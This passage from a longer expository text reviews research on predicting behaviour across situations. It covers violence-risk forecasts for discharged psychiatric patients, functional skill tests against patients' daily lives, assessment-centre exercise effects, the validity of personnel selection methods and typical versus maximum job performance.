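If the ward lacks the situations in which a patient becomes violent, staff can look for those situations in his past. Monahan recommended this in 1981, drawing on a method that Daryl Bem and David Funder had proposed three years earlier. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* lists three questions: in what kinds of situation has this person been violent, what kinds will he face in future, and how similar are they?

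To answer them, a clinician takes a list of statements about situations, such as "is unstructured" or "is characterized by the presence of an authority figure". The clinician, or the patient himself, sorts these into nine categories by how typical each is of the situations in which the patient has been violent. For example, "victims tend to be female" is highly typical if all four of his previous assaults were on women, and neither typical nor untypical if two were on women and two on men. The clinician then describes the patient's likely future in the same terms and compares the two descriptions.

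Much about the patient's future will be unknown, but a single fact can change the forecast. If a man has only ever attacked his wife, and she has divorced him and moved to another city, the risk is probably much lower than if he were going home to her. The method can also help staff choose between two placements by showing which has fewer of the features that have led to violence before.

The forecast has two parts, which are easy to confuse:

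P(violence) = P(S) × P(violence if S) + (1 − P(S)) × P(violence if not S)

A patient's risk of violence after release depends partly on how likely he is to meet the kind of situation that provokes him. Suppose a man has a 40% chance of becoming violent in a year when other men repeatedly challenge him, and a 5% chance in a year when they don't. If he moves somewhere with a 10% chance of such challenges, his overall risk for the year is 8.5%. If the chance of such challenges is 80%, his risk is 33%. A team that knows him well but doesn't know where he will live can't tell which figure applies.

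Some evidence suggests that the future setting matters this much. Shah, in *Dangerousness and Mental Illness*, cites research by George Fairweather on how former mental patients adjusted to life in the community. Accurate predictions depended on knowing about where the patient would live, including jobs and family support, rather than on measures of personality or behaviour in hospital. In a study of 327 men leaving prison in Massachusetts, 65% of those who found a job lasting at least a month in their first three months completed 18 months of parole successfully, compared with 36% of the others. If the two groups had been equal in size, this would be a correlation of 0.29. However, the men who found work might have succeeded anyway, and men can fail parole without being violent.

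Some people may create the situations in which they become violent, wherever they are. Shah describes a study by Hans Toch and Douglas Grant of 128 men with a history of repeated violence, including prisoners and police officers. Some of these men saw a threat to their reputation in encounters that other people would have ignored, and others went out of their way to prove they were fearless. A man like this may get into fights on a farm as well as in a city, because he can start a conflict with very little provocation. His behaviour on the ward should therefore be unusually informative about his behaviour after release.

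The matching method needs enough past incidents to reveal a pattern. Even the long observation at the Wediko camp produced only moderately stable profiles, and four assaults in a man's police file are much weaker evidence. If all four victims were women, this may be because he attacks only women, or because he lived only with his wife and her sister.

Evidence also suggests that violent people are not very specialised. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, reviews research in which offenders seldom kept to one type of crime, and the same was true of patients who offended after leaving maximum-security hospitals. Choosing the same victim again may be an exception. If a man has attacked only one woman, someone he knows, her absence should therefore lower the forecast of his risk of violence, but it is not a good reason to assume that he is safe.

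Staff now use a partial version of this approach. The HCR-20, a widely used checklist of risk factors, covers the patient's history, his present condition and the management of future risk, including his plans, support and likely stress. However, it covers the new setting only in general terms and leaves out the step Bem and Funder proposed, which is to match an individual patient's past situations to his future ones.

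### Risk instruments and the 0.40 barrier

Since the 1990s, researchers have usually reported the accuracy of these forecasts as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who became violent had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 means the forecast is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every patient who became violent scored higher than every patient who did not.

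The AUC's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the base rate, as the percentage of correct alarms does. Monahan's much-quoted conclusion, cited by a US Supreme Court justice in a death penalty case, was that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence. Because that figure depends on the base rate, it does not show that they were guessing.

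Mossman converted the early studies' results to AUCs and got 0.48 for Cocozza and Steadman's study, 0.76 for Kozol's and 0.82 for the Patuxent study. He estimated that clinical forecasts had an average AUC of 0.69 over a few days, 0.72 over one to six months and 0.67 over three to five years. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so forecasts over a few days were not clearly better than those over several years.

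Later instruments replaced much of the clinician's judgment with fixed lists of risk factors. According to Buchanan, the best-known ones had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76 in validation studies in the 1990s, and results after 2000 ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples totalling 24,827 people and found a median AUC of 0.72 for instruments designed to predict violence. *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* reports an AUC of 0.77 for a more recent Swedish model. The researchers measured this in the population they used to develop the model, and it may be less accurate elsewhere.

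To compare these results with the barrier at 0.40, we have to convert them into correlations. If the risk scores of violent and non-violent patients follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation between the score and a yes-or-no outcome is then

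r = d / √(d² + 1/(p × q))

where p is the share of patients who become violent and q is the share who don't. For an AUC of 0.72, d is 0.82. If half the patients become violent, r is 0.38, and if one in ten does, r is 0.24. The table gives the same conversion for other values:

| AUC | 50% violent | 25% violent | 10% violent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
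| 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

A typical instrument, with an AUC of 0.72, does not exceed a correlation of 0.40 at any base rate. Better instruments exceed it where violence is common. When only one patient in ten becomes violent, as in the first two years after release, an instrument would need an AUC of about 0.85 to exceed 0.40, which is higher than any of the results above.

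These figures are based on whether or not a patient was violent. If we instead treat violence as the top tenth of an underlying scale, as in the screening example at the start, an AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 with that scale, and an AUC of 0.77 to roughly 0.5. Whether the better instruments pass the 0.40 barrier therefore depends on which correlation we use, even though they identify exactly the same patients either way.

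Buchanan calculates how many patients a hospital would have to detain to prevent one of them from being violent. If 10% of patients would be violent, the hospital would have to detain ten without a risk assessment instrument, and between five and six with one that identifies 73% of violent patients and correctly clears 63% of the others. If only 3.6% would commit a serious assault, the hospital would have to detain 15 even with the instrument. Making the instrument 20% better at identifying violent patients would reduce this only to about 13.

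Buchanan suggests that much of the instruments' predictive power comes from criminal history or from things that go with it. An instrument that relies on a man's convictions predicts his future conduct in the community from his past conduct there. It might therefore be accurate even if his behaviour on the ward did not predict his behaviour outside.

Collecting more information about individuals has improved prediction less than many researchers hoped. The MacArthur researchers considered 134 variables, but when they tested the resulting method on new patients, its AUC was 0.63 for one definition of violence and 0.70 for another. Arthur had observed much the same in the armed forces.

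It is unclear whether anything other than a lack of knowledge limits how accurately violence can be predicted. Chaiken, Chaiken and Rhodes (1994), in *Predicting Violent Behavior and Classifying Violent Offenders*, point out that a behaviour's rarity does not limit how well it can be predicted. Tay-Sachs disease affects far fewer than 1% of people, yet a test for one enzyme identifies everyone who will develop it. Before anyone knew about the enzyme, the disease must have seemed impossible to predict.

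But violence may have no equivalent of the enzyme. Buchanan raises the possibility that chance plays a part in each patient's life, so that if the same year happened twice, different patients would be violent. A patient might get through the year without violence because a stranger who would have insulted him took a different bus. If enough violence depends on chance events like this, forecasts would be far from certain even with complete knowledge of the patient and the place he is going to.

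## Psychiatric patients' skills on the ward, in tests and in daily life

Most patients who leave a psychiatric hospital will never attack anyone, but nearly all of them have to eat, pay bills and get on with other people. Researchers can observe these everyday activities far more often than violence. Several early studies found that patients who did well in hospital did not reliably do well at home, even though ward staff seem well placed to judge everyday skills, since they watch patients wash, eat and talk for weeks.

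### Adjustment in hospital and at home

Ellsworth and colleagues (1968) asked patients, their families and hospital staff how well the patients were adjusting. Lehmann, Mitchell and Cohen (1978), in *Environmental Adaptation of the Mental Patient*, cite this study and one by Polak (1971) as showing that adjustment in hospital had little relationship to adjustment after release. Similarly, *Comparison of rehospitalized and nonrehospitalized psychiatric patients* cites a 1975 study by Willer and Miller in which even patients who had reached their treatment goals in hospital were not much more likely to adjust well afterwards or to stay out of hospital.

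Neither paper gives a correlation when it repeats these conclusions, so "little relationship" could mean anything from 0 to perhaps 0.25. The ratings may also differ because staff on the ward and a wife at home apply different standards, as teachers and parents do.

Lehmann and his co-authors avoided this problem in their own study by asking the same patients about both places. They interviewed 60 people admitted to a community mental health centre in New York. Each patient answered questions about six needs, such as company, responsibility and time alone, and then similar questions about how well the hospital met them. The smaller the gap between the two sets of answers, the better the patient's "fit" with the hospital. Interviewers repeated the questions at the patient's home within two weeks of discharge.

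Among the 42 patients who completed both interviews, fit in hospital correlated at 0.28 with fit at home. Twenty-five of them (60%) were in the same half of the group both times, almost exactly the share expected at that correlation if scores follow a bell curve. Even 0.28 may overstate how far adjustment carries over, because someone who gives contented answers about one place may do so about any place.

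A relative or friend also rated each patient's symptoms at home. Fit in hospital was almost unrelated to these ratings, and its correlation with how long the patient stayed out of hospital was 0.04. Fit did predict the length of the hospital stay, which averaged 35 days for patients with above-average fit and 22 for the others. As a group, the patients rated the hospital better than home for company and close support, so a patient may seem settled on the ward because they are lonely elsewhere.

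### Anthony and Jansen's review

In 1984 William Anthony and Mary Jansen reviewed research on which people with severe mental illness would manage to work. *Unique Issues in Assessing Work Function Among Individuals With Psychiatric Disabilities* (MacDonald-Wilson, Rogers and Anthony, 2001) restates their conclusions. Symptoms, diagnosis and tests of intelligence, aptitude and personality all predicted work poorly, and a person's ability to function in one environment did not predict their ability to function in a different type. The best predictors were previous employment, the ability to get along with others, and ratings of work skills in a simulated workplace. According to Tsang (2010), the review significantly influenced psychiatric rehabilitation and directly affected the design of programmes that help patients find and keep jobs.

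The conclusion about environments can't be true of all environments, because a simulated workplace also differs from a real job, and ratings made there were among the best predictors. The two findings are compatible if prediction depends on how similar the settings are. Like a real job, a workshop has a supervisor, a starting time and dull tasks that need finishing, while a ward has little of this. Later research also softened the conclusion about symptoms. MacDonald-Wilson and her co-authors describe several studies that found a modest relationship between symptoms and work, especially for symptoms such as withdrawal.

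### What patients can do and what they do

Rehabilitation researchers distinguish competence, what a patient can do when asked, from performance, what the patient does unprompted. For example, a patient may be able to cook a meal but not do so unless asked. The distinction between maximum and typical performance at work is similar.

The best-known test of competence in this field is the UPSA, the University of California San Diego Performance-Based Skills Assessment. It takes about half an hour, during which the patient acts out everyday tasks in front of an examiner. *Performance-based instrument to assess functional capacity in community-dwelling older adults* lists five parts:

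1. In the planning part, the patient organises an outing.
2. The finance part includes tasks such as counting out money and paying a bill.
3. For communication, the patient uses a telephone, for example to call the emergency number or change a medical appointment.
4. The transport part is about using public transport.
5. For household chores, the patient plans a shopping trip.

The examiner scores each part, and the total runs from 0 to 100. A short version, the UPSA-B, has only the finance and communication parts.

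In the test, the examiner gives the patient a bill and a telephone and tells them to begin. At home, the patient has to notice the bill, decide to deal with it and have enough money in the bank. The test measures none of this, so a patient who scores high may still leave bills unopened at home.

### Test scores, housing and work

Szabo, Merikle and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Relationship between Performance on the University of California Performance Skills*, reviewed 73 sets of data on the UPSA in schizophrenia. Individual studies reported these correlations between patients' scores and their lives:

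| What researchers compared with the UPSA | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Everyday functioning on a rating scale, the SLOF | 0.19 to 0.57 |
| Independence of living situation | 0.21, 0.44 and 0.48 |
| Having a job | 0.09 and 0.19 |
| Getting competitive work, weeks worked and wages | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.43 |
| Social functioning, on a questionnaire | 0.10 to 0.29 |

The highest correlation is with the SLOF (Specific Level of Functioning scale), on which a caregiver or clinician usually rates the patient. But the SLOF mainly covers what the patient could do without help, so the correlation is largely between tested competence and the rater's opinion of competence. In some studies, it disappeared when patients rated themselves.

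Test scores correlate fairly strongly with independent living for this kind of research, but the reason isn't clear. Staff may place the more capable patients in their own flats, and people who live alone get more practice at paying bills. Most of the studies measured skills and circumstances at the same time, so they can't rule out these explanations or show that the test can forecast who will cope.

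The test is nearly useless for identifying who has a job, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variance. The correlation of 0.43 with hours worked comes from one study, in which scores were not related to having a job. Skills may matter more for how much someone works than for whether they are hired, but a single result is weak evidence for this.

Szabo and colleagues, some of whom worked for the drug company Takeda, also give pooled correlations of 0.45 for the SLOF, 0.31 for independent living and 0.04 for employment. These correlations compare whole studies rather than individual patients, for example by correlating each study's average test score with the share of its patients who lived independently. If one city has both better-educated patients and more flats for them, a correlation can appear across studies even when, within each study, test scores are unrelated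 to where patients live. The review therefore does not establish the average correlation across individual patients.

### Asking patients by phone

A rating scale depends on what someone remembers or happens to see. In *What Do People With Schizophrenia Do All Day?* (2019), Granholm, Holden and colleagues instead gave smartphones to 100 outpatients and prompted them to fill in a survey seven times a day for a week. On each survey, the patients ticked what they had done in the past hour, such as housework, a hobby, paid work or watching television. They answered 85% of the surveys and received a dollar for each one.

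Patients' UPSA-B scores correlated at 0.01 with the share of their activities that was productive, and at −0.05 with their number of social contacts. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.21.

Unreliable measures don't explain a result this low. When patients repeated the week of surveys a month later, their levels of productive activity in the two weeks correlated at 0.74. *Randomized controlled trial of computer-based treatment of social cognition in schizophrenia* gives the retest reliability of the UPSA as 0.63 to 0.80 over periods of up to three years. Taking the lowest of these figures, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as

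0.4 × √(0.63 × 0.74) = 0.27

which is outside the confidence interval. Patients differed quite consistently in how much they did, but these differences had little to do with their skills on the test.

A questionnaire about which activities patients carried out correlated more strongly with the phone surveys, at 0.25, although both relied on patients' own reports. The surveys also recorded only whether patients did an activity, not how well, so a patient who burned dinner counted the same as one who cooked it properly. The UPSA might predict that difference in quality.

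In *Correlates of real-world goal-directed behavior in schizophrenia*, Merchant, Moran and colleagues (2021) prompted 63 outpatients four times a day for a week and got a somewhat different result. Patients with higher UPSA-B scores were more likely to report at least one activity with a goal, such as an errand or seeing friends. (The abstract calls this link negative, but the results show it was positive.) Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.03. On average, patients reported such an activity at 74% of prompts, and ten more points would raise this to roughly 79%. The link was barely significant, and it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' lack of motivation and pleasure.

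They suggest that housing may explain why their result differs from Granholm's. All but one of their patients lived in the community, while some of Granholm's lived in supported housing. Understanding a letter about a medical appointment matters much more to someone who lives alone than to someone whose support worker reads the letter and drives him there. This explanation remains a guess, because both samples were modest and the studies defined useful activity differently.

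More recent work has mostly tried to improve the measurements. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a 2024 overview, describes short mental tests that people take on their phones several times a day, because ability varies with the day and the surroundings. In 2026, *A process-oriented functional capacity assessment* scored the UPSA in a new way that includes how people approach each task, which the usual score omits. Better measures of competence might still correlate weakly with daily life if something other than competence determines whether patients use their skills.

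### Why patients may not use their skills

In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients pass a test of cooking a meal. At home, 32 of these 80 cook regularly, and so does one of the 20 who failed. The correlation between passing the test and cooking regularly at home is only 0.30, even though cooking depends heavily on being able to cook. Failing the test predicts behaviour at home much better than passing it does, because 19 of the 20 patients who failed don't cook regularly, while only 32 of the 80 who passed do.

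Some of those 48 may lack motivation, which is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Granholm and colleagues cite several studies that found this to be a key reason for the gap between capacity and performance. They also tracked some patients' locations by GPS, and found that the distance patients travelled was more closely related to lack of motivation than to measures of functioning. Patients may also not try because they expect to fail, or because they spent years in an institution where other people did everything for them.

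Money and housing also affect what patients do. Patients who know how to take the bus still can't ride it without the fare, and residents of a home where staff cook every meal have little reason to cook. In Granholm's study, patients who lived independently reported about 0.7 of a standard deviation more housework than those in supported housing. They may have been more skilled, but they also had more housework to do.

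Family support can help or hinder patients. In a small pilot study from 1973, *Environmental Supports and Post-Hospital Adjustment*, Lyon found that patients with a stable home life had fewer symptoms three months after discharge. But a mother who pays her son's bills may also be the reason he never pays them himself, and this would not be apparent from his test score. Her help can also hide a lack of skill, since the bills get paid whether or not he could manage them.

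Disability payments complicate forecasts of work in particular. The United States pays them to people who cannot do "substantial gainful activity", which in 2001 meant earning at least $740 a month. MacDonald-Wilson and colleagues report that up to a third of those who left the disability rolls because they were working later returned. A patient whose illness comes and goes could sensibly turn down a full-time job he is able to do if it would put a steady income at risk. In one study of simulated work, the performance of people the authorities had judged disabled overlapped considerably with that of people they had not judged disabled. There are older claims that payments prolong illness itself. Lyon cites a 1947 study of soldiers in which war neuroses seemed to last longer with compensation, but the soldiers with the most lasting problems may also have been the most likely to receive it.

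### Trying out the job

A trial period in the actual job removes much of the guesswork, because the patient has to get up, travel, put up with the supervisor and come back the next day. American disability authorities have included job tryouts in their guidelines for assessing ability to work since the 1980s, along with work samples and observation in work-like situations.

The Carleton figures for conscientiousness give a rough idea of how much a trial might help. If two acts in the same setting correlate at 0.29, an average of 20 observations in the job would correlate with long-run behaviour in that job at

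√(20 × 0.29 / (1 + 19 × 0.29)) = 0.94

compared with 0.42 for 20 observations in some other setting. This is surely too optimistic for psychiatric patients. The calculation treats behaviour as stable apart from chance, and a severe illness can change it within weeks. The patient also knows that he is on trial.

MacDonald-Wilson and her co-authors describe a study by Robert Liberman and colleagues in which patients' productivity in a simulated workplace predicted whether they would hold a job for one month, but not for three months or longer. Liberman's team concluded that they had measured present capacity, which predicts future employment only if it stays much the same. They recommended repeated assessments for people whose condition fluctuates. Ability at daily tasks such as self-care predicted employment but was unrelated to performance in the simulation.

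There is less evidence for trials in real jobs. MacDonald-Wilson and colleagues name them as a method of assessment but give no figure for how well they predict later employment. Such trials appeal partly because they resemble previous employment, the best predictor in Anthony and Jansen's review. A work history reflects whether someone turned up for work as well as whether they could do the job, but it also reflects employers' prejudices and the state of the local economy.

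Another way to narrow the gap is to take the support into the new setting. Lyon describes a 1969 project by Fairweather and colleagues in which former patients lived together in a "Lodge", with guidance and growing independence. This kept more of them out of hospital than leaving them to manage entirely on their own did. MacDonald-Wilson and her co-authors report that vocational programmes can triple employment among people with psychiatric disabilities, to between 30% and 55%. Most of that gain can't come from choosing better candidates, so many people a forecaster would have expected to stay unemployed must have been able to work with the right help.

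## Assessment exercises, work tests and the job

Employers can rarely give every applicant a trial in the real job, so some simulate parts of it. An assessment centre is a procedure in which a group of candidates completes several exercises over a day or more. They might discuss a problem without an appointed leader, work alone through an in-tray of letters and memos, and deal with an angry customer played by an actor. Trained assessors rate each candidate on several qualities. *Assessment Center Construct Validity*, a thesis from the University of Georgia, lists persuasiveness, verbal communication and consideration for others as examples for the group discussion.

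People at an assessment centre do different exercises within a day or two. Assessors rate many of the same qualities in each exercise, on the same scales, because the employer wants to know how persuasive someone is in general and not just in one discussion. This makes an assessment centre a convenient test of cross-situational consistency.

### Ratings that follow the exercise

Paul Sackett and George Dreher (1982) analysed ratings from centres in three organisations. If assessors were measuring general qualities, a candidate's persuasiveness in the discussion should correlate more strongly with his persuasiveness in other exercises than with, for example, his planning in the discussion. They found the opposite in all three:

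| Organisation | Same quality, different exercises | Different qualities, same exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.65 |

In organisation A, how persuasive a candidate seemed in one exercise barely predicted how persuasive he would seem in the next. His various ratings within an exercise were close to a single judgment of how well he had done it. Psychologists call this the exercise effect.

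Critics objected that Sackett and Dreher had used the wrong analysis and that their three centres were unusual. *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* responded with two new data sets and three studies by other researchers, in which exercises again affected ratings more than qualities did. Woehr and Arthur's 2003 review of many more centres found average correlations of 0.34 for the same quality in different exercises and 0.55 for different qualities in the same exercise. The gap was smaller than in organisations A and B, but in the same direction.

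Researchers disagree more about how much of the variation in ratings comes from exercises and how much from the qualities being rated. Lievens and Conway (2001) attributed about a third to each. Bowler and Woehr (2006) also attributed about a third to exercises, but only about a fifth to qualities. Jackson and colleagues (2016) separated more sources of variation in the ratings of 698 candidates, and attributed barely 1% to specific qualities. Nearly all the reliable variation came from differences in how well candidates did overall and in particular exercises. Part of the disagreement probably arises because some models don't separate overall performance from specific qualities. A candidate who does well at everything gets high ratings for persuasiveness in every exercise, and in such a model those ratings can look like evidence of a specific quality.

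### Faulty ratings or different behaviour

Suppose a candidate gets 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness in the group discussion and 2 with the angry customer. The assessors may have misjudged him at least once, or he may really be more persuasive with colleagues than with customers. The same two explanations are possible when parents and teachers rate a child differently.

There are good reasons to doubt the ratings. An assessor may have to judge half a dozen qualities from half an hour of behaviour, and a good overall impression can raise the ratings of all of them. If a different assessor rates each exercise, differences in strictness lower the correlations between exercises. *The Search for Construct Validity of Assessment Centers* reports that assessors rated a quality more consistently across exercises, and distinguished it better from other qualities, when candidates' behaviour gave clearer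 evidence of it. However, these qualities predicted job performance hardly any better than the others, and the centre as a whole predicted it very poorly.

How ratings group also depends on the rating procedure. Robie and colleagues (2000) found that ratings grouped by exercise when assessors rated every quality in one exercise, as is usual, and by quality when assessors rated one quality in every exercise. This doesn't show that the second procedure is more accurate, because an assessor who was impressed by a candidate's persuasiveness in the discussion may expect to see it again with the customer. The counsellors at Newcomb's camp seem to have filled in details to match their overall impressions in much the same way.

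Filip Lievens (2002) tested the two explanations more directly by having assessors rate recorded candidates. He arranged for some candidates to behave consistently across exercises and others inconsistently. Ratings of the same quality agreed well across exercises for the consistent candidates and poorly for the others. Competent assessors can therefore produce an exercise effect just by describing what they see. Lance and colleagues (2000) also found that candidates' scores on the exercise factors were related to outside measures such as mental ability and job performance, which would be unlikely if these factors were only rating errors.

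In 2006, Lievens and colleagues compared 30 sets of ratings and found that ratings of a quality agreed better between two exercises when both gave candidates a chance to show it. Similarly, behaviour at Wediko and in Furr and Funder's laboratory was more consistent between situations that had more in common. Someone working alone through an in-tray has few chances to be persuasive, so his rating for persuasiveness there may do little to predict how he argues in a meeting.

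Both explanations are probably partly right, but Lievens's experiment suggests that assessors don't cause most of the exercise effect. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (2011) notes that some researchers want to stop rating general qualities and instead rate how well candidates perform each task. Meriac et al. (2014) report that researchers still disagree about whether assessment centres can measure such qualities.

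*Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* defends the qualities by noting that most of the critical research used ratings from single exercises. Employers can combine a candidate's ratings across all the exercises. If ratings of persuasiveness correlate at 0.34 between exercises, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average over five exercises a reliability of 0.72. That average might still mostly reflect how well the candidate did in general, but this may not matter to an employer choosing whom to hire.

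### How well selection methods predict job performance

In personnel selection, a method's validity usually means the correlation between candidates' scores and a later measure of their work, most often a supervisor's rating. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research on 19 methods, and employers and psychologists treated their figures as standard for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated many of these figures in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that the correlations are "considerably lower than previously thought".

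| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job, such as repairing a machine or writing a report. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers use a common scoring guide. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation.

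In the 1998 figures, four of the six methods have correlations above 0.4. In the 2022 figures, only structured interviews do, at 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variance in performance. That correlation is an average. By the 2022 estimates, the validity of structured interviews mostly lies between about 0.18 and 0.66, depending on the interview and the job.

The estimate of 0.42 also includes a correction for error in supervisors' ratings. If those ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a common estimate, structured interviews correlate with the uncorrected ratings at only about 0.42 × √0.6 = 0.33. Like the correction for poor crime records, this one is fair when judging a forecast, because the error is in how the outcome is measured. But the correlation may overstate how well interviews predict the work itself if an applicant's charm impresses both the interviewer and the future supervisor.

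Work samples and assessment centres resemble the job far more than an interview does, so their lower figures are surprising if similarity improves prediction. The comparison in the table isn't fair, since the methods were mostly tried on different people in different jobs. The figure for work samples also fell in large part because of newer data, as well as changes in the statistical corrections. Still, resembling the job's tasks is evidently not enough to produce a high correlation.

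### The dispute over range restriction

Many of the other differences between the two sets of figures come from corrections for range restriction. An employer has to choose among all the applicants but sees the work only of those it hires, just as a hospital can follow up only the patients it releases.

With u as the spread of scores among employees divided by the spread among applicants, the usual correction is

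r_corrected = r / √(u² + r² × (1 − u²))

Suppose a mental ability test correlates with supervisors' ratings at 0.25 among employees. Correcting for error in the ratings, again assuming a reliability of 0.6, raises this to 0.32. Correcting for range restriction then raises it to 0.45 if u is 0.67, a value that earlier research on such tests used, but only to 0.33 if u is 0.96.

The right value of u depends on the study's design. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and follow up those who are hired. Schmitt et al. (1984) note that employers very commonly use the test scores to choose among these applicants, which restricts the range. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees. The employer hired them by some other method, so the range of their scores on the new test is restricted only to the extent that the test correlates with that method.

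Sackett and his co-authors argued that earlier reviewers had estimated u mainly from studies with much stronger restriction and then applied it to concurrent studies too. The size of the restriction in a concurrent study follows from

u = √(1 − r_z² × (1 − u_z²))

where r_z is the correlation between the new test and the original hiring method, and u_z is the restriction on scores from that original method. If a company hired the best tenth of its applicants by interview, and applicants' scores followed a bell curve, u_z is 0.41. With a correlation of 0.3 between the interview and the new test, u is 0.96, so even very selective hiring barely narrows the range of test scores. To bring u down to 0.67, the interview and the test would have to correlate at about 0.81, which is implausible for two methods meant to measure different things.

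They therefore recommended leaving concurrent studies uncorrected unless researchers have credible information about u. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Leaving a study uncorrected amounts to assuming that u is 1, which is open to doubt. Employers may combine several hiring methods that together are closely related to the new test, and weak performers resign or lose their jobs before researchers arrive. Another objection is that mental ability may matter more in complex jobs, which a single average would hide.

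The formula supports Sackett's argument that hiring by a loosely related method is unlikely to restrict the range strongly. It doesn't show how much the range narrows when people later leave. To measure that, researchers would have to compare employees with the original applicants. Until they do, the uncorrected correlations are better read as cautious estimates, probably somewhat below the true values.

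For mental ability, newer data have made the dispute less important. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after their corrections. Even if employees' scores were only 0.67 times as spread out as applicants' (the old value of u) and supervisors' ratings had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be only 0.30. To reach 0.4, employees' scores would have to be less than half as spread out as applicants'.

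Job performance also changes over time. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, describe a study by Deadrick and Madigan of sewing machine operators, who did routine work in a stable setting. Their output in one month correlated more strongly with output in the next month than with output four months later. If workers change rank even when the job stays the same, a test given at hiring cannot predict their performance equally well at every later point.

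### Supermarket cashiers

Another reason work tests predict ordinary work less well than expected may be that people usually know they are being tested. Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli (1988) studied supermarket cashiers, whose speed is easy to measure. Electronic scanners recorded how fast each cashier processed goods on ordinary working days. The researchers also timed the cashiers on standard loads of groceries, after telling them to work as fast as they could without making mistakes.

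The cashiers did the same task at the same kind of till in the test and on ordinary days, but the correlation between their speeds in the two settings was only 0.14 among new employees and 0.32 among those who had been there longer. Each group had several hundred cashiers, so small numbers can't explain the low correlations. A manager who hired the fastest people in the test would have had a team only slightly faster than average on ordinary days.

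Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished maximum performance, the best people can do, from typical performance, what they usually do. They argued that people show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and are tested briefly enough to keep up the effort. Real situations lie between these extremes. For example, a cashier on an ordinary day may notice that her manager is watching.

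In an invented example, Anna scans 25 items a minute in the test but 15 on ordinary days, because she finds the work dull. Ben scans 20 in the test and 18 on ordinary days. The test ranks Anna first because she is more able, although Ben works harder and serves more customers on ordinary days.

Customers and shops may also account for some of the low correlation. A cashier's usual speed can depend on how much people buy, how long the queue is and whether regular customers like to chat. The test removes these influences and the differences in motivation. In a 2007 article, Sackett wrote that few studies had compared typical and maximum performance fairly, using the same kind of measure at about the same time.

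Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, combined the available studies and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.42. It varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study, but not meaningfully with the timing of the measurements. The 2022 figure for structured interviews is also 0.42, but this is a coincidence, as the two figures measure different things. In one respect 0.42 is more discouraging here, because it relates performance on a task to performance on the same task.

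### What an observer changes

Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), measured what people do differently when they know someone is watching. They asked students to spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The work was dull enough that eight people left early and gave up their reward. Each student sat alone at a computer with games and free access to the internet. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, said no more than "just checking how you're doing", watched for five minutes and left.

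| | Alone, before | Watched | Alone, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The 138 students who finished worked harder while the experimenter was there, but they didn't use better search methods. Ability also mattered more during that period, when scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated with performance at 0.50, compared with 0.33 before and 0.25 after. The share of time students spent on the task correlated with performance at 0.41 while the experimenter was watching, and at 0.59 and 0.55 when they were alone.

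Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli explained such a pattern by arguing that performance depends on both ability and motivation. A test makes nearly everyone try hard, so the remaining differences are mainly in ability. In this respect, a test is a strong situation, like a locked ward.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that typical performance is the sum of ability and motivation, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that test performance depends on ability alone. Even with perfect measurement, test performance and typical performance would correlate at √0.5, or 0.71. The correlation would fall to 0.42 if ability accounted for only 18% of the variance in typical performance.

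The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Students worked harder when the experimenter watched, but their effort varied about as much as before. The watched period lasted only five minutes, so chance probably added to the variation. Performance in that period correlated 0.65 with performance before it and 0.49 with performance after it, well above the figures for the cashiers. After correction for unreliability, these correlations are about 0.90 and 0.72. A five-minute visit from an experimenter is a much smaller change in conditions than the move from a timed test to weeks of ordinary shifts.

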